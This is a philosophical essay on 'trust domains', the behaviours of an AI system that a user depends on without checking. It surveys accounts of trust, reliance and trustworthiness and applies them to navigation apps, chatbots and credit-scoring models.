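# Trust domains: what a user must be able to verify before relying on an AI system

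## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness when the thing relied on is a machine

People who use artificial intelligence act on outputs that they mostly cannot check. Philosophers, engineers and regulators discuss this dependence as a matter of trust. The European Union's proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act, for example, drew inspiration from a set of Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, as Zanotti and colleagues note in *Keep Trusting* (2023). Hardly anyone trusts a system in every respect. A trust domain is the part of a system's behaviour that a user has reason to include in their trust, given what they use the system for. To work out what belongs in that domain and what a user must be able to verify about it, we need to distinguish reliance, trust and trustworthiness, which people often treat as the same in everyday speech.

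People find it natural to say that they trust Google Maps to find the fastest route, and *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff, 2023) starts from that fact. A driver who follows a navigation app to an appointment in an unfamiliar city trusts it at least to pick roads that exist and are open, to give each instruction before the turn, and to get her there about when it predicts. She may also be counting on things she never thinks about, such as the app keeping her location from strangers.

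In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the essay that set the terms of the modern philosophical debate, Baier remarked that people trust strangers in foreign cities to give them correct directions or admit that they don't know the way. A navigation app may give no such warning and may draw the same solid line from an out-of-date map as from a current one.

Reliance is the least disputed of the three ideas. To rely on something is to act on the supposition that it will do a certain thing, a definition that *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) takes from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. The action succeeds only if the thing behaves as supposed. People rely on ticket sellers, microwave doors and the tide. They don't have to believe that all will go well. A driver who is late and lost may follow a navigation app while half expecting it to be wrong,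 but she relies on it as much as a confident driver does, because her arrival depends on it. People can also rely on something without noticing, as most drivers do with the satellites that fix their position on the map.

Trust is an attitude rather than a way of acting. It helps people rely on someone or something without repeated questioning, and philosophers disagree about what else it requires. Trust is usually limited to particular tasks. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, someone might trust a neighbour to water the plants but not to look after a daughter. Philosophers call this three-place trust (A trusts B to do X), and most treat it as the basic kind. In Baier's version, A trusts B with some valued thing C. She noticed that B can then go wrong by doing too much. For example, a babysitter who decides on her own to repaint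 the nursery has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if she meant it kindly.

Trustworthiness is the property of the trusted party that makes trust in it well placed. People often trust what is not trustworthy, such as a swindler or a navigation app with a five-year-old map, and they sometimes ignore an app that is excellent. Whether a machine can be trustworthy in the full sense, or only reliable (able to perform its intended function without failure, which engineers typically model as a probability over time), depends on what trust is, and there is disagreement about that.

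### Trust in agents

Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something only an agent can supply. Baier gives the example of a local grocery where someone has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves. Customers who have no choice but to keep buying there still rely on the shop, but they no longer trust it. Baier thought they had lost confidence in other people's good will. One can rely on a person's habits, a thief's fear of the security guard or a shopkeeper's wish for profit without trusting any of these people. Her best-known illustration is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. Baier first defined trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

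Richard Holton argued in 1994 that to trust someone is to take a stance towards them as a participant in a relationship, which brings a readiness to feel betrayed. When a machine fails, we are only disappointed. Karen Jones (1996), quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, described trust as optimism about another's good will and reasoned that only things with wills can have good wills. She counted firms and government bodies as having wills, but not machinery. Since she concluded that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", she excluded machinery because it lacks a will, not because it is manufactured. A navigation app is plainly machinery in this sense. A driver whom it sends into a dead end may swear at it, but on this view she would be confused to think that it had betrayed her.

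Good will has proved a weak account of what separates trust from reliance. Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient can trust a doctor purely for their professionalism, and Holton observed that a confidence trickster relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. Katherine Hawley replaced good will with commitment. If a colleague always brings too much lunch and you eat the leftovers, you are only relying on the colleague. If the two of you have discussed tomorrow's lunch and you have said how much you look forward to it, you can reasonably feel betrayed when no lunch appears. A shelf that gives way under a vase has broken no commitment. In all these accounts, betrayal remains the sign that there was trust.

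### Trust in objects

Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022) accepts a sense of betrayal as the sign of trust but rejects the view that only agents can be trusted. Climbers talk of trusting a rope, and earthquake survivors write that they can no longer trust the ground. A philosopher of Baier's school would call this loose talk for reliance. Nguyen responds by comparing two walks. On ordinary ground, people walk while thinking of other things. On a muddy field full of gopher holes, they examine each spot before stepping on it, and they stay wary even when they put their full weight down. They rely on the ground on both walks, but they trust it only on the first, and a collapse would bring shock and some sense of betrayal only there.

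To trust something, in this sense, is to rely on it while setting aside the question of whether it is reliable. Viehoff divides the unquestioning attitude that Nguyen describes into a disposition to accept immediately that the thing will perform and a disposition to deflect questions about that acceptance. Because dispositions come in degrees, trust does too, and a passing doubt does not end it. Nguyen thinks that creatures with limited minds need this attitude. Someone who follows their online calendar without question has made it a working part of their own agency, so its failure feels like a failure of memory or an unsteady hand. Nguyen does not morally blame a rope that fails, and he presents the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust alongside the kind people have in agents.

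A driver using a navigation app compares each instruction with the street signs on Monday. By Friday she turns when the voice tells her to and thinks about her meeting. She relies on the app to arrive on both days, but her attitude has changed from caution to trust.

Perhaps she really trusts the people who made the app. Goldberg has suggested something similar about designed objects. Nguyen replies that the makers of many artefacts, including machine-learning systems, can no longer fully understand or control them. He also gives the example of a climber who has to decide whether an old rope will hold after its particular history of use and abuse. The manufacturer's good intentions do not settle that question. The example shows that doubting a thing is different from doubting its maker. It is weaker evidence that "trust" is the right word, since Jones could accept every detail and say that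 the climber is deciding whether to rely on the rope, not whether to trust it.

The two accounts also sort some cases differently. If Kant's neighbours had stopped checking whether he was on time, they would have trusted him by Nguyen's definition but only relied on him by Baier's. Emma Gordon (2022) describes people who seem to trust someone while monitoring them, which fits an agent-centred account but is a problem for Nguyen's. Viehoff takes such conflicts as a sign that the two sides cannot simply conclude that they have found two kinds of trust, although he allows that trust may turn out to be a plural concept.

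### Whether to speak of trust in AI

Pepijn Al thinks that people should not extend the concept of trust to AI. His *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) responds to three arguments from defenders of trust in AI: that some people do experience trust towards these systems, that people already trust animals and institutions, and that a new kind of relation should not be judged by the standards of human relations. Drawing on Jones and Thomas Simpson, who both asked why people came to need the concept of trust, Al argues that trust helps people cope with depending on one another. Someone who trusts a friend with a secret signals "I'm counting on you", and a trustworthy friend treats that as a further reason to keep quiet, so the trust itself reduces the risk that the secret gets out. In *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, a short essay for general readers, Al explains that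 nothing similar happens with current AI systems. For example, YouTube's recommendations do not improve because a viewer trusts the algorithm. Dogs, however, can respond to trust, and so can institutions through the people in them.

Al's practical worry is about responsibility. Blaming Google Maps for a wrong turn doesn't affect the next route, but blaming its developers might. A driver should therefore rely on the app and trust the people who build it and the organisations that deploy it.

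Al's article limits the claim to narrow AI. It clearly applies to a navigation app, because nothing in the app registers that the driver is counting on it. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, because a user can type that a great deal depends on the answer, and those words become part of the input and may change the output. It is a further question whether such a change could ever amount to taking someone's dependence as a reason, but "trusting it makes no difference" is no longer obviously true of every system. Al's example of a hospital that delivers perfect care through indifferent staff is also awkward. Al holds that such a hospital cannot be trustworthy, but a patient choosing where to have an operation might well care more about the perfect care.

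Viehoff changes the question. He treats the matter as one of conceptual engineering, the branch of philosophy that asks which concepts people would do best to use. Astronomers did something similar in 2006 when they adopted a definition of "planet" that left Pluto out. Viehoff asks four things of a concept of trust:

- It should separate trust from mere reliance.
- It should explain why trusting can be rational and how it makes cooperation possible.
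- It should fit the feelings that people have when trust fails.
- It should make sense of distrust, which is more than the absence of trust.

Viehoff finds that neither side has a clearly stronger case. The feelings that follow a failure, for instance, support the agent-centred side less than they seem to, because many failures between people, like those of objects, do not merit the word "betrayal". A student who skips an online office hour only annoys the teacher. He suggests that the cases share the sudden reversal of an expectation, which objects can also cause.

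That verdict assumes that everyone knows which concept they are using, but real speakers may apply the word "trust" to machines and keep the associations it has between people. Critics such as Mark Ryan fear that talk of trustworthy AI will mislead people about what the systems can do and let companies evade responsibility. Viehoff takes this danger seriously, but he also worries that if machines are not the sort of thing anyone can trust or distrust, a company could dismiss a public complaint as a category mistake. He is inclined to think that, at present, it matters more that people can distrust the systems that large firms more or less force on them, though he admits that this is partly a guess about the effects of words. A follower of Al could reply that the driver can still distrust the company and call its app unreliable, which is already damaging. Viehoff sees some reason to favour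 middle positions such as Philip Nickel's, on which users can expect a system to serve its purpose and the blame for failure goes to its designers.

Ferrario proposes to stop looking for the extra ingredient and start with what people expect from relying on AI. They expect reliance to be appropriate, meaning that the outputs serve the goal; efficient, meaning that it takes no more time and attention than necessary; and calibrated, meaning that it is grounded in what the system can do. In Ferrario's example, a lung specialist named Bob uses an AI system to decide whether an X-ray shows COVID-19. Bob relies appropriately when he follows a correct prediction and when he goes by his own judgement against an incorrect one. He over-relies if he acts on incorrect predictions and under-relies if he sticks to his own view too often.

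In this scheme, trust is a property that reliance has to varying degrees. Ferrario builds on work by Mariarosaria Taddeo and by Michele Loi and colleagues. Other things being equal, the level of trust falls as the user puts more effort into monitoring and rises with the expected gain, which grows with the user's confidence that the system will succeed. Bob reads the documentation, interrupts colleagues for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. His colleagues do equally well with far less effort, so they rely on the system with more trust than he does. All reliance involves some trust, and a trustworthy system is one whose capabilities give people reasons to rely on it with a high level of trust.

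This approach lets researchers measure these things without first agreeing on what trust is, though Ferrario concedes that the quantitative model still needs systematic empirical testing. Philosophers who care about betrayal will feel that he has changed the subject, as he expects.

### Good and bad grounds for relying

Al cannot leave verification to other people, because although his driver has placed no trust in the app, she still acts on a supposition about it, and her evidence for that supposition may be good, poor or absent. Two drivers might follow the same route and arrive at the same minute, one relying on the app after months of seeing it steer around closed roads in this city, the other relying on it because the map looks nice. Both got what they wanted, but the second driver was lucky. Ferrario allows that appropriate reliance may be accidental, which is why he adds calibration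 as a separate demand. When Bob decides whether to rely on a prediction, he cannot look up whether it is correct (if he could, he would not need the system), so he has to go by what he knows of the system's capabilities. He can still be unlucky, because even a system that is nearly always right is sometimes wrong.

The problem also remains if the driver trusts the app's developers instead. She would be trusting them to do something, such as keep the map current or have the app warn her when its traffic data are out of date. She needs some idea of what they have committed to doing and some reason to think they do it.

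A driver who trusts a navigation app with what Nguyen calls an unquestioning attitude needs a justification for relying on it before she sets off, even more than other drivers do, because she no longer checks its directions against the street signs. Distrust also has to be specified by function, since she might doubt the app's arrival times but not its directions.

Before relying on a system, a user needs evidence about the specific behaviour her plan depends on. Clear spoken instructions and an attractive map are real merits in a navigation app, but a driver can't use them to judge whether the app has data on a bridge that closed this morning.

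## What a trust domain is

A driver who says "I trust my navigation app" doesn't say what she trusts it to do, under what conditions, or what she wants from it. Those details are most of what anyone would need to judge whether she should trust it. Philosophers have added them to their descriptions of trust one at a time, and these additions supply most of what a definition of a trust domain needs.

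### What a statement of trust leaves out

The driver's sentence has the form "A trusts B", which philosophers call two-place trust. The more usual three-place form, "A trusts B to do X", adds the task. In *Contextual Trust*, Kearns (2022) suggests that an item needs its own place if swapping it for another can make the trust disappear while everything else stays the same.

Domenicucci and Holton hold that trust is fundamentally two-place, like love and friendship. Paul Faulkner goes further and treats the one-place "X is trusting" as basic. *Trust within Limits* (2018) rejects both views, along with the orthodox three-place view, in favour of "X trusts Y in domain D". It argues that only a notion of trust that includes a domain can make sense of how trust relates to distrust and trustworthiness, and that this notion explains why people who trust wisely are selective about what they trust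 others with.

Some writers on AI consider trust only in relation to a particular task. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) leaves general trust aside and examines when people are warranted in trusting an AI system to do a particular thing. *A Logic of Knowledge and Justifications, with an Application to Computational Trust* (2024) includes the task in its notation. One formula records that an agent trusts a program with respect to a task, and another specifies the task, such as classifying every picture in a given list correctly. This is about as exact as a statement of trust can get, but it is narrower than most people's reliance, such as that of a driver who follows a navigation app without a list of junctions in mind.

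Karen Jones used a wider unit in her 2012 account of trustworthiness. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, a manuscript version of that account, B is trustworthy with respect to A in a "domain of interaction" D if and only if B is competent in that domain and would take A's counting on her there as a compelling reason to act. Other reasons can outweigh a compelling reason, but not easily. Jones remarks that people rarely count on each other for one specific act. More often they want help with a loosely described project or someone to look after a thing they value. For example, someone who minds a friend's flat for a week has no complete list of duties, but she should bring in the post and ring a plumber if a pipe bursts.

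This looseness works between people because the trusted person helps to manage it. In Jones's sense, a trustworthy person must recognise that someone is counting on her, and roughly for what. Jones would also like people to signal accurately where others can and cannot count on them, which she calls rich trustworthiness. *Relativistic Conceptions of Trustworthiness* (2021) goes further with the example of a man named Robbins, whose wife cannot fly a plane. If she would refuse to let him rely on her as a pilot, the paper counts her refusal as evidence that she is trustworthy, and not merely at certain tasks. She can respond well to his trust by doing what he expects or by correcting the expectation.

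A navigation app with an old map does neither. The friend in the flat will help to work out the limits of what she has taken on, but the driver has to set the limits herself or get somebody to set them for her. Chatbots sometimes decline a question or warn that an answer may be wrong, which resembles the refusal by Robbins's wife. But if a user relies on these warnings, a missing one will mislead her as badly as a wrong answer.

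The conditions also matter. A navigation app may give excellent directions in a well-mapped city and poor ones on forest tracks. Kearns lent a car to an English friend who had recently got an American licence in a quiet suburb, and the friend drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco. Kearns still trusts the friend to drive alone in the suburbs but not in the city, and concludes that trust needs a fourth place for context, as in "A trusts B to do X in context C". One could object that driving in a suburb and driving in a city are different actions, so three places are enough. Kearns resists this, but either analysis works for a trust domain, as long as the description of the behaviour includes the conditions.

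Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, puts a goal in the fourth place instead. A trusts B to perform an action that matters for a goal G, and G makes the action desirable. Chen assumes this structure without arguing for it, and concedes in a note that some trust fits neither the three-place nor the four-place form, because people sometimes trust a person generally, without a particular task in mind. The goal is hard to leave out when describing trust in machines. Two drivers may trust the same app to find the fastest route, but a route that is five minutes slower may matter only to the driver with a train to catch.

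Kelsall (2022), in *'Trusting-to' and 'Trusting-as'*, points out that there is also a relationship behind every three-place statement. In one case, John tells Charlie a secret and Charlie promises to keep it. He does, but only to curry favour with John, who is rich and well connected. Charlie did what John trusted him to do, but John also trusted him as a friend, and a friend's motive matters a great deal. Kelsall argues that the relationship determines whether a motive matters, so a general account of trustworthiness does not have to require any particular motive. A lawyer who kept John's secret to protect her fees would presumably have done everything that John trusted her, as a lawyer, to do.

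People also bring such unspoken expectations to machines. Someone who uses a chatbot as a reference book expects correct answers, and someone who confides in it also expects privacy, even if nobody has promised it.

### A working definition

These accounts contain the parts of a working definition. A behaviour of a system belongs to a user's trust domain for a given purpose when it meets two conditions:

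- **Dependence:** the success of the purpose, or a cost that the user would not accept in pursuing it, depends on the behaviour.
- **No checking:** the user will act without checking the behaviour each time.

"Behaviour" here means anything the system does or fails to do, including effects that the user never sees.

The dependence condition draws mainly on Jones's analysis of counting on. People count on something when they build an expectation into their plans that will leave them worse off if it turns out false. They expect many things without counting on them. A driver may expect the app to mark her route in blue, but her plan would still work if the line were green. As with reliance in general, she can count on things that she doubts or has never noticed.

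The clause about cost covers harms that don't stop the user from achieving her purpose. Suppose the app gets the driver to her appointment on time but passes a record of her movements to a data broker. She would never have used the app on those terms. She may never have thought about data brokers, so the clause has to cover what she would refuse if she knew about it, not only what she has already refused. People are often unsure what they would refuse, so this part of the boundary will be unclear, and anyone who draws it on a user's behalf may draw it in the wrong place.

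The app announces each turn aloud and also shows it as an arrow on the screen, so each signal backs up the other. The driver's arrival depends on at least one of them working in time for the turn, not on either one in particular. The behaviour to put in the domain is therefore that at least one signal works in time.

Placing a behaviour in the domain means only that its failure would matter, not that the user must investigate it. This answers a more serious worry, that dependence puts too many behaviours in the domain. The driver's arrival depends on the app not freezing her phone, not changing language halfway and not directing her into a river. Similarly, Kearns observes that anyone who orders a coffee trusts the barista not to poison it. The list of things that must not happen is endless, and no user could investigate them all. But ordinary experience already gives the driver good evidence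 about failures like these, so she can concentrate on the behaviour for which her evidence is thin.

The no-checking condition excludes anything the user inspects before acting on it. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft an email and reads every line before sending it doesn't have to trust the chatbot to get the tone right. In general, a trust domain shrinks as checking gets easier. It can also grow while the system stays the same. The driver added the app's directions to her trust domain when she stopped comparing them with the street signs.

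A check counts only if it would reveal the failure in time for the user to act on it. Someone who has a chatbot translate a letter into Japanese but cannot read Japanese has not checked the translation by looking it over. Finding a museum's doors locked is not a check of its opening hours either, because the tourist has already made the trip.

This condition concerns what the user does, not how she feels. Nguyen would say that a driver who follows the app in dread, because she is late and lost, doesn't trust it. The app's directions are still in her trust domain, because her arrival depends on them and she isn't going to check them. This stretches the word "trust" a little, but it lets people who disagree about whether anyone can trust a machine share the definition. Al, who thinks that drivers should rely on their apps rather than trust them, can read "trust domain" as the behaviour that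 a driver's reliance has to cover, and both conditions stay the same.

Kearns's own theory comes close to this definition. For Kearns, A trusts B to do X in context C when A takes B's doing X as a means to one of A's ends and, in that context, adopts an unquestioning attitude towards it. Means and ends cover much of what dependence covers, but they miss hidden harms such as the loss of the driver's location privacy, since that privacy is not a means of reaching her appointment. Kearns also builds the context out of facts about the truster and the truster's beliefs, including beliefs about the other party's record. That is right for a theory of when people trust. If a bridge closed this morning and the driver hasn't heard, her trust in the app is unchanged. But her arrival now depends on whether the app's data include the closure, so including it belongs to her trust domain whether or not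 she has ever thought about it.

The definition leaves open whether the system will behave as the user needs. She has reason to include a behaviour in her trust because her plan depends on it, whether or not she has reason to believe the system will deliver it. An up-to-date map belongs in the driver's trust domain even if her app's map is five years old. In that case she should find another app or go back to reading the street signs.

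### A calculator, a navigation app and a chatbot

The trust domain is different from what a system does well, what its maker approves it for, and what a user in fact trusts it with, though these are easy to confuse. With a pocket calculator, confusing them usually does no harm. Someone splitting a restaurant bill needs the calculator to add and divide correctly and to display the digits legibly. It can also compute square roots, which she doesn't need for the bill. She trusts it with the arithmetic, and everything she depends on is well within the calculator's abilities and the uses its maker intended.

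A builder can still make a mistake with the same calculator. To find the total length of two boards, each five feet six inches long, he types 5.6 plus 5.6, gets 11.2 and reads it as eleven feet two inches. The correct total is eleven feet. The calculator added the decimals correctly, as its maker intended, but the builder's plan depended on its handling feet and inches, and he did not check that it could. Handling feet and inches was in his trust domain, but the calculator had never been capable of it, and no amount of testing its arithmetic would have revealed the problem.

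The differences show up more often with a navigation app. The app may be very good at finding petrol stations, but a driver with a full tank doesn't need one. Its maker may have designed it for cars, but a cyclist who uses it still depends on it to keep her off motorways. The maker's intentions may affect whom she can blame afterwards, and they give her a reason to suspect that nobody has tested the app's routes for bicycles.

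People may trust the app with more or less than their trust domain includes. A driver may believe every restaurant rating in the app when she has no plans to eat out. Her trust then extends beyond her trust domain, which does her no harm for now. She may also doubt the app's arrival times, having seen them go wrong, and still use them to decide when to leave home because she has no better estimate. The arrival times are then in her trust domain even though she does not trust them.

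A tenant who wants to move out pastes her lease into a chatbot and asks how much notice she has to give. If she is going to act on the answer without reading the lease, she needs the chatbot to find the right clause, report any exception that applies to her, and not make up rules. She may also need the lease, which contains her name and bank details, to stay private. She doesn't need the summary to be well written, and a clear summary of the wrong clause is worse for her than a clumsy one that makes her look again. Even if the maker advises users not to rely on the chatbot for legal matters, the answer is still part of her trust domain if she relies on it anyway.

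*Caveat usor* (2023) defines trusting an AI system as a source of information in domain D as having an attitude of not questioning what the system delivers concerning D. For the tenant, D might be leases, or the law in general. This may describe her state of mind accurately, but it gives the wrong boundary for verification. A subject such as the law is far wider than her question, so she would not need evidence about most of it. The definition also leaves out what happens to her bank details after she pastes in the lease, because that is not something the chatbot delivers on any subject.

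### Trust domains in computer security

*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026), a framework for high-risk automated systems, defines a trust domain as a boundary within which a security analyst treats control as shared. Anyone who can administer, update or break into one part is treated as able to affect the rest. The boundary depends on the threat model, the analyst's description of the attacks to guard against, and need not follow the edges of a machine, a company or a building. Two components on different continents form one domain if the same party controls both. Two components in one device can form separate domains if different parties independently control their code, keys and means of activation. This engineering sense differs from that of some philosophers, who use "trust domain" for whatever one person has entrusted to another.

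Drawing these boundaries is meant to show who could bring about an action alone. Suppose a bank's payment system requires approval from two programs, but one administrator can rewrite the rules of both. That administrator can release the money alone. Under the framework, the number of components doesn't matter when one domain controls them all.

*Developing a Trust Domain Taxonomy for Securely Sharing Information Among Others* (2015) describes trust domains as arrangements people set up to share data. Someone in a certain role owns the data and sets a policy that limits what others may do with it. The taxonomy also lists controls and evidence as essential to a trust domain.

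These boundaries and a user's trust domain can change independently. The diner and the builder may share a calculator, with no change in who controls it, and still depend on different behaviour from it. A driver's trust domain can span several security domains, because her arrival may depend on one company's app, another's phone and a third's traffic data. If the app's maker bought the traffic company, an analyst would have to redraw the security boundary, but the driver would still need the same things from her directions. She would have a new reason to worry about them, since one break-in could now corrupt both the map and the traffic reports.

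### A domain that moves with the costs

A formal definition from computer science comes closer to the user's trust domain. In *Utility-based Decision-making in Distributed Systems Modelling*, Anderson, Collinson and Pym (2013) set out to describe the part of a system, or the group of other agents, that a given agent trusts. They represent each agent as a process, a description of the steps it can take. Each process draws on resources such as money or computer memory. A utility function ranks an agent's options, taking into account what else is in the system.

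Their main example is a banker with a confidential presentation on a USB stick. At a client's office, where the banker assumes that a firewall protects the network, opening the presentation has a utility of 0.7 and doing nothing has a utility of 0.5, so the banker opens it. At home, on a computer that an attacker has compromised, the utilities are 0.1 and 0.2, so the banker does nothing. The options are the same in both places, but the surroundings determine which has the higher utility.

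To define a trust domain, Anderson and colleagues reinterpret the utility function as a cost function. Each choice has a cost, and the costs of all the choices in a finite run of the process add up to a total. The definition then needs four ingredients:

- an agent;
- a property that has to hold at the end of the run;
- the agent's cost function;
- an upper limit on the total cost.

A context consists of other agents and their resources. It belongs to the agent's trust domain if the agent can complete a run in it that ends with the property holding and the total cost within the limit.

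In an extension of the example, the banker can share data with a lawyer, who can pass it on to a third party. The required property is something like the bank keeping a good credit rating while it shares data. Sharing leaves the banker no worse off than withholding the data if the third party is a client, and no better off if the third party is an attacker. The banker's trust domain for sharing therefore includes the lawyer and the client but not the attacker.

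Because an agent's trust domain depends partly on its cost function, a change in costs can move the boundary even when every other agent stays the same. Anderson and colleagues illustrate this with two agents, E and F, and two possible cost functions for E. Under the first function, F lies outside E's trust domain at both of the cost limits they consider. Under the second, F is outside at the lower limit but inside at the higher one. Users of ordinary software differ in the same way. Two drivers may use the same app to get to work on time, and it may reveal their location to strangers. One considers this a nuisance, but the other is hiding from a violent former partner and would not accept the risk however much time the app saved her. Under the formal definition, the app can fall within the first driver's trust domain and outside the second's.

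Changing the required property also changes the domain. The three computer scientists deliberately keep the property and the cost separate. They remark that economists would tend to fold the property into the utility function, and logicians would tend to express the cost limit as another proposition. Keeping them separate lets a modeller rule out an impossible choice instead of giving it an infinitely negative utility. The dependence condition has the same two parts, success and unacceptable cost. The separation is useful to users because a driver can arrive on time and still incur an unacceptable cost.

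In the formal definition, a trust domain contains contexts, such as a system with a client in it, whereas in the working definition it contains behaviours, such as keeping a location private. Under the working definition, the privacy of her location belongs to the trust domain of the driver in hiding, and the app is unfit for her purpose because it does not protect that privacy. The formal definition also does not represent checking separately, although a modeller could include the effort of checking as a cost.

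It is also more permissive than a user would want, because it requires only that the agent has some run that ends well. In the model of the USB stick, the client may either log the banker in or do nothing, and the model does not specify which. One good run of such a client would be enough to put a context in the banker's trust domain, however many other runs went badly. A driver wants to know that her app will behave as she needs on this journey, or at least on nearly all journeys like it.

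## How the purposes of use set the domain

A parent who signs a child up for an AI homework tutor may want to know whether it will follow the curriculum. The example comes from *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done* (2026), which says that any proposal about trust must include user scenarios, because users are the ones who grant trust. A tutor might explain long division well but use a method that the child's teacher marks as wrong. This is a serious failure if the parent wants better marks, but it hardly matters if the parent just wants the child to be able to divide.

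### From a purpose to a list of behaviours

A user, or somebody acting for her, can work out a trust domain from a purpose in four steps:

1. Name the purpose in enough detail to tell success from failure.
2. List what the system must do for the purpose to succeed.
3. Add the conditions that the user takes for granted, such as privacy and no harm to others.
4. Drop whatever makes no difference, along with anything the user will check each time.

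A purpose like "better marks in this teacher's maths class by the summer" is specific enough for the parent to know if the tutor has failed. "Help with homework" is too vague to start from, because almost anything the tutor does could count as help.

The list of what must happen can follow a pattern from formal ontology, the study of basic categories and relations, which computer scientists use to model data. *On the Relation of Instrumental Dependence* (Biccheri, Borgo and Ferrario, 2023) describes dependence as a relation between an agent, the person or artefact that the agent depends on, an event, and a goal. The agent depends on the artefact when the artefact takes part in an event that satisfies the goal. For the parent, one such event is the tutor explaining tonight's exercise in the way the teacher will mark it. Even the right events may not be enough, since the child could fall ill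 before the exam, but illness stays off the list because the tutor has no part in it.

People seldom think about conditions they take for granted until one fails, so a checklist helps. Biccheri and colleagues describe one that the computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie drew up for dependable systems. Besides reliability, it includes availability (the system is ready when needed), safety (no catastrophic consequences for users or the environment), confidentiality (no unauthorised disclosure of information), integrity (no improper changes to the system) and maintainability (engineers can repair and modify it). The parent may need the tutor to be available the night before a test and to keep the child's messages from advertisers. Laprie thought that a system's specification rests on an agreement between people or companies, which can be implicit. The parent has probably never discussed advertisers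 with anybody, so any agreement about them would be implicit.

To see what to drop, she can imagine a behaviour being different and ask whether the system would still serve her purpose without drawbacks she can't accept. The tutor's cartoon owl could be a fox, unless the child refuses to work without the owl. Some details matter more than they seem to. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi and colleagues (2021) give the example of a user who expects a text classifier to ignore the number of commas. They count such an expectation as relevant if meeting it helps the model do what the user trusts it to do. Commas are irrelevant to a tutor that only teaches division. But if the tutor also marks practice essays and rewards commas, a child could learn to add needless ones, which would not earn praise at school.

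### One credit score, two trust domains

Jacovi and colleagues also describe an AI model that scores applicants for credit. A loan officer who relies on the score risks lending to somebody who later defaults. An applicant risks a refusal, or a higher interest rate, on a loan that she deserves. They use the case to show that trust involves risk, and it also shows how one system can have two trust domains. The four steps might go like this:

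| Step | Loan officer | Applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Lend to people who will repay | Get a loan on terms that suit her finances |
| What must happen | Scores separate likely repayers from likely defaulters among this bank's applicants | Her score reflects her own finances, whatever her race or background |
| Taken for granted | The model complies with lending law and keeps the bank's data secure | Her data stay private, and the bank can explain a refusal and correct a mistake |
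| Makes no difference | Whether the model could also predict who will move house | The bank's average losses on loans |

The officer needs to know which of the model's scores she can rely on, and she can't learn that from its overall accuracy. Jacovi and colleagues compare two models that each give the right answer half the time on a yes-or-no question. One guesses at random, while the other makes its mistakes in a pattern that an explanation can reveal. Suppose that 1,000 people apply, half salaried and half self-employed, and the second model is right about 400 of the salaried applicants and only 100 of the self-employed. An officer who knows this can use the scores for salaried applicants and ignore the rest. She can't do this with the random model, though its overall accuracy is the same. The paper concludes that what people call trust in a model's correctness is really trust that they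 can tell the cases it gets right from the cases it gets wrong.

Overall accuracy is even less useful to the applicant. Suppose a model assesses 900 long-term residents and 100 recent immigrants, and is right about 855 of the residents and 60 of the immigrants. Its overall accuracy of 91.5% may satisfy the loan officer, but the model is wrong about 40% of the immigrants. The officer and the applicant also weigh errors differently. The bank loses most when the model approves someone who defaults, because turning away a good customer costs it only the profit on the loan. For an applicant who would repay, the error that matters is a wrongful refusal.

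Evidence that satisfies the officer may therefore be nearly useless to the applicant. Jacovi and colleagues note that a test for discrimination may have to differ from a test of general performance. For example, a developer could compare the model's results on two large, realistic collections of people of different races.

The applicant also has to decide what she means by fair treatment. Suppose that 80 out of 100 applicants in one group would repay, and 50 out of 100 in another. A model that never made a mistake would approve 80 people from the first group and 50 from the second, so the groups would have equal error rates but different approval rates. It could equalise the approval rates only by refusing applicants in the first group who would repay or approving applicants in the second who would default. Equal error rates and equal approval rates are both among the formal measures of fairness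 that Jacovi and colleagues mention. They point out that no measure captures the whole social requirement and no system can satisfy all the measures. An applicant who expects to repay will probably care most about the rate of wrongful refusals among people like her. A campaigner for wider access to credit may care more about approval rates.

### Nickel on entitlement

These lists record what the officer and the applicant need. If the model doesn't meet one of those needs, the model may be at fault, or the user may have expected something that nobody offered. One possible standard for deciding this is the system's function, meaning what people made it, sell it or maintain it to do. A system's function may differ from a user's purpose. For example, the bank's model has the function of predicting defaults, but the applicant's purpose is to get a house.

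Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, argues that anyone who trusts a piece of technology is committed to two claims about some performance: that it is worth relying on, and that she is entitled to rely on it. Nickel uses the entitlement to explain why people get angry with machines. If they had only predicted that a machine would work, its failure should leave them puzzled at most, because even a likely event sometimes doesn't happen. Someone who bets on heads has no good reason to be angry with a coin that lands tails, but does have reason to be angry if a vending machine fails to register the coin as money, since coins are supposed to work as money.

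The entitlement Nickel describes is weaker than a right against another person. Somebody who saves a document before going home is entitled to find it the next day, though nobody has a duty to provide it. The entitlement rests mainly on what the artefact is for, and it holds by default until there is a specific reason for doubt. Nickel aims to show that people have this attitude and that it explains their reactions, such as anger when an artefact fails. He doesn't try to show that the attitude is ultimately legitimate, so a sceptic can still attribute the anger to bad temper.

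Nickel links trust to reliance to show that people can trust an artefact and not only its makers. If someone trusts an entity to perform in a particular way, there must be a salient possibility that she, or somebody she cares about, will rely on it to do so. He applies this principle to his Honda. When he turns the ignition, he relies on the ignition system firing. Honda's employees don't perform that action, and nobody would normally say that they caused the car to start. He therefore doesn't rely on them to fire the ignition, and by the principle he doesn't trust them to do it either, so if he trusts anything to do it, it must be the car.

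The argument works for the firing of the ignition, but the driver can still trust Honda's employees with something else, such as having built an ignition system that fires. A follower of Al, who wants drivers to trust people and merely rely on machines, could accept the example and reserve the word "trust" for what the employees did.

Nickel says that the evidence a person needs that a technology is worth relying on depends on her aims, her interests and how averse she is to risk. A cautious loan officer with a small budget might demand a better record than a large bank would. The model's function then determines what the officer is entitled to, which plainly includes scores that predict default. The applicant has a weaker claim, because the model is there to serve the bank. She would do better to appeal to public norms, which Nickel applies to safety and privacy and which could also cover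 fair lending.

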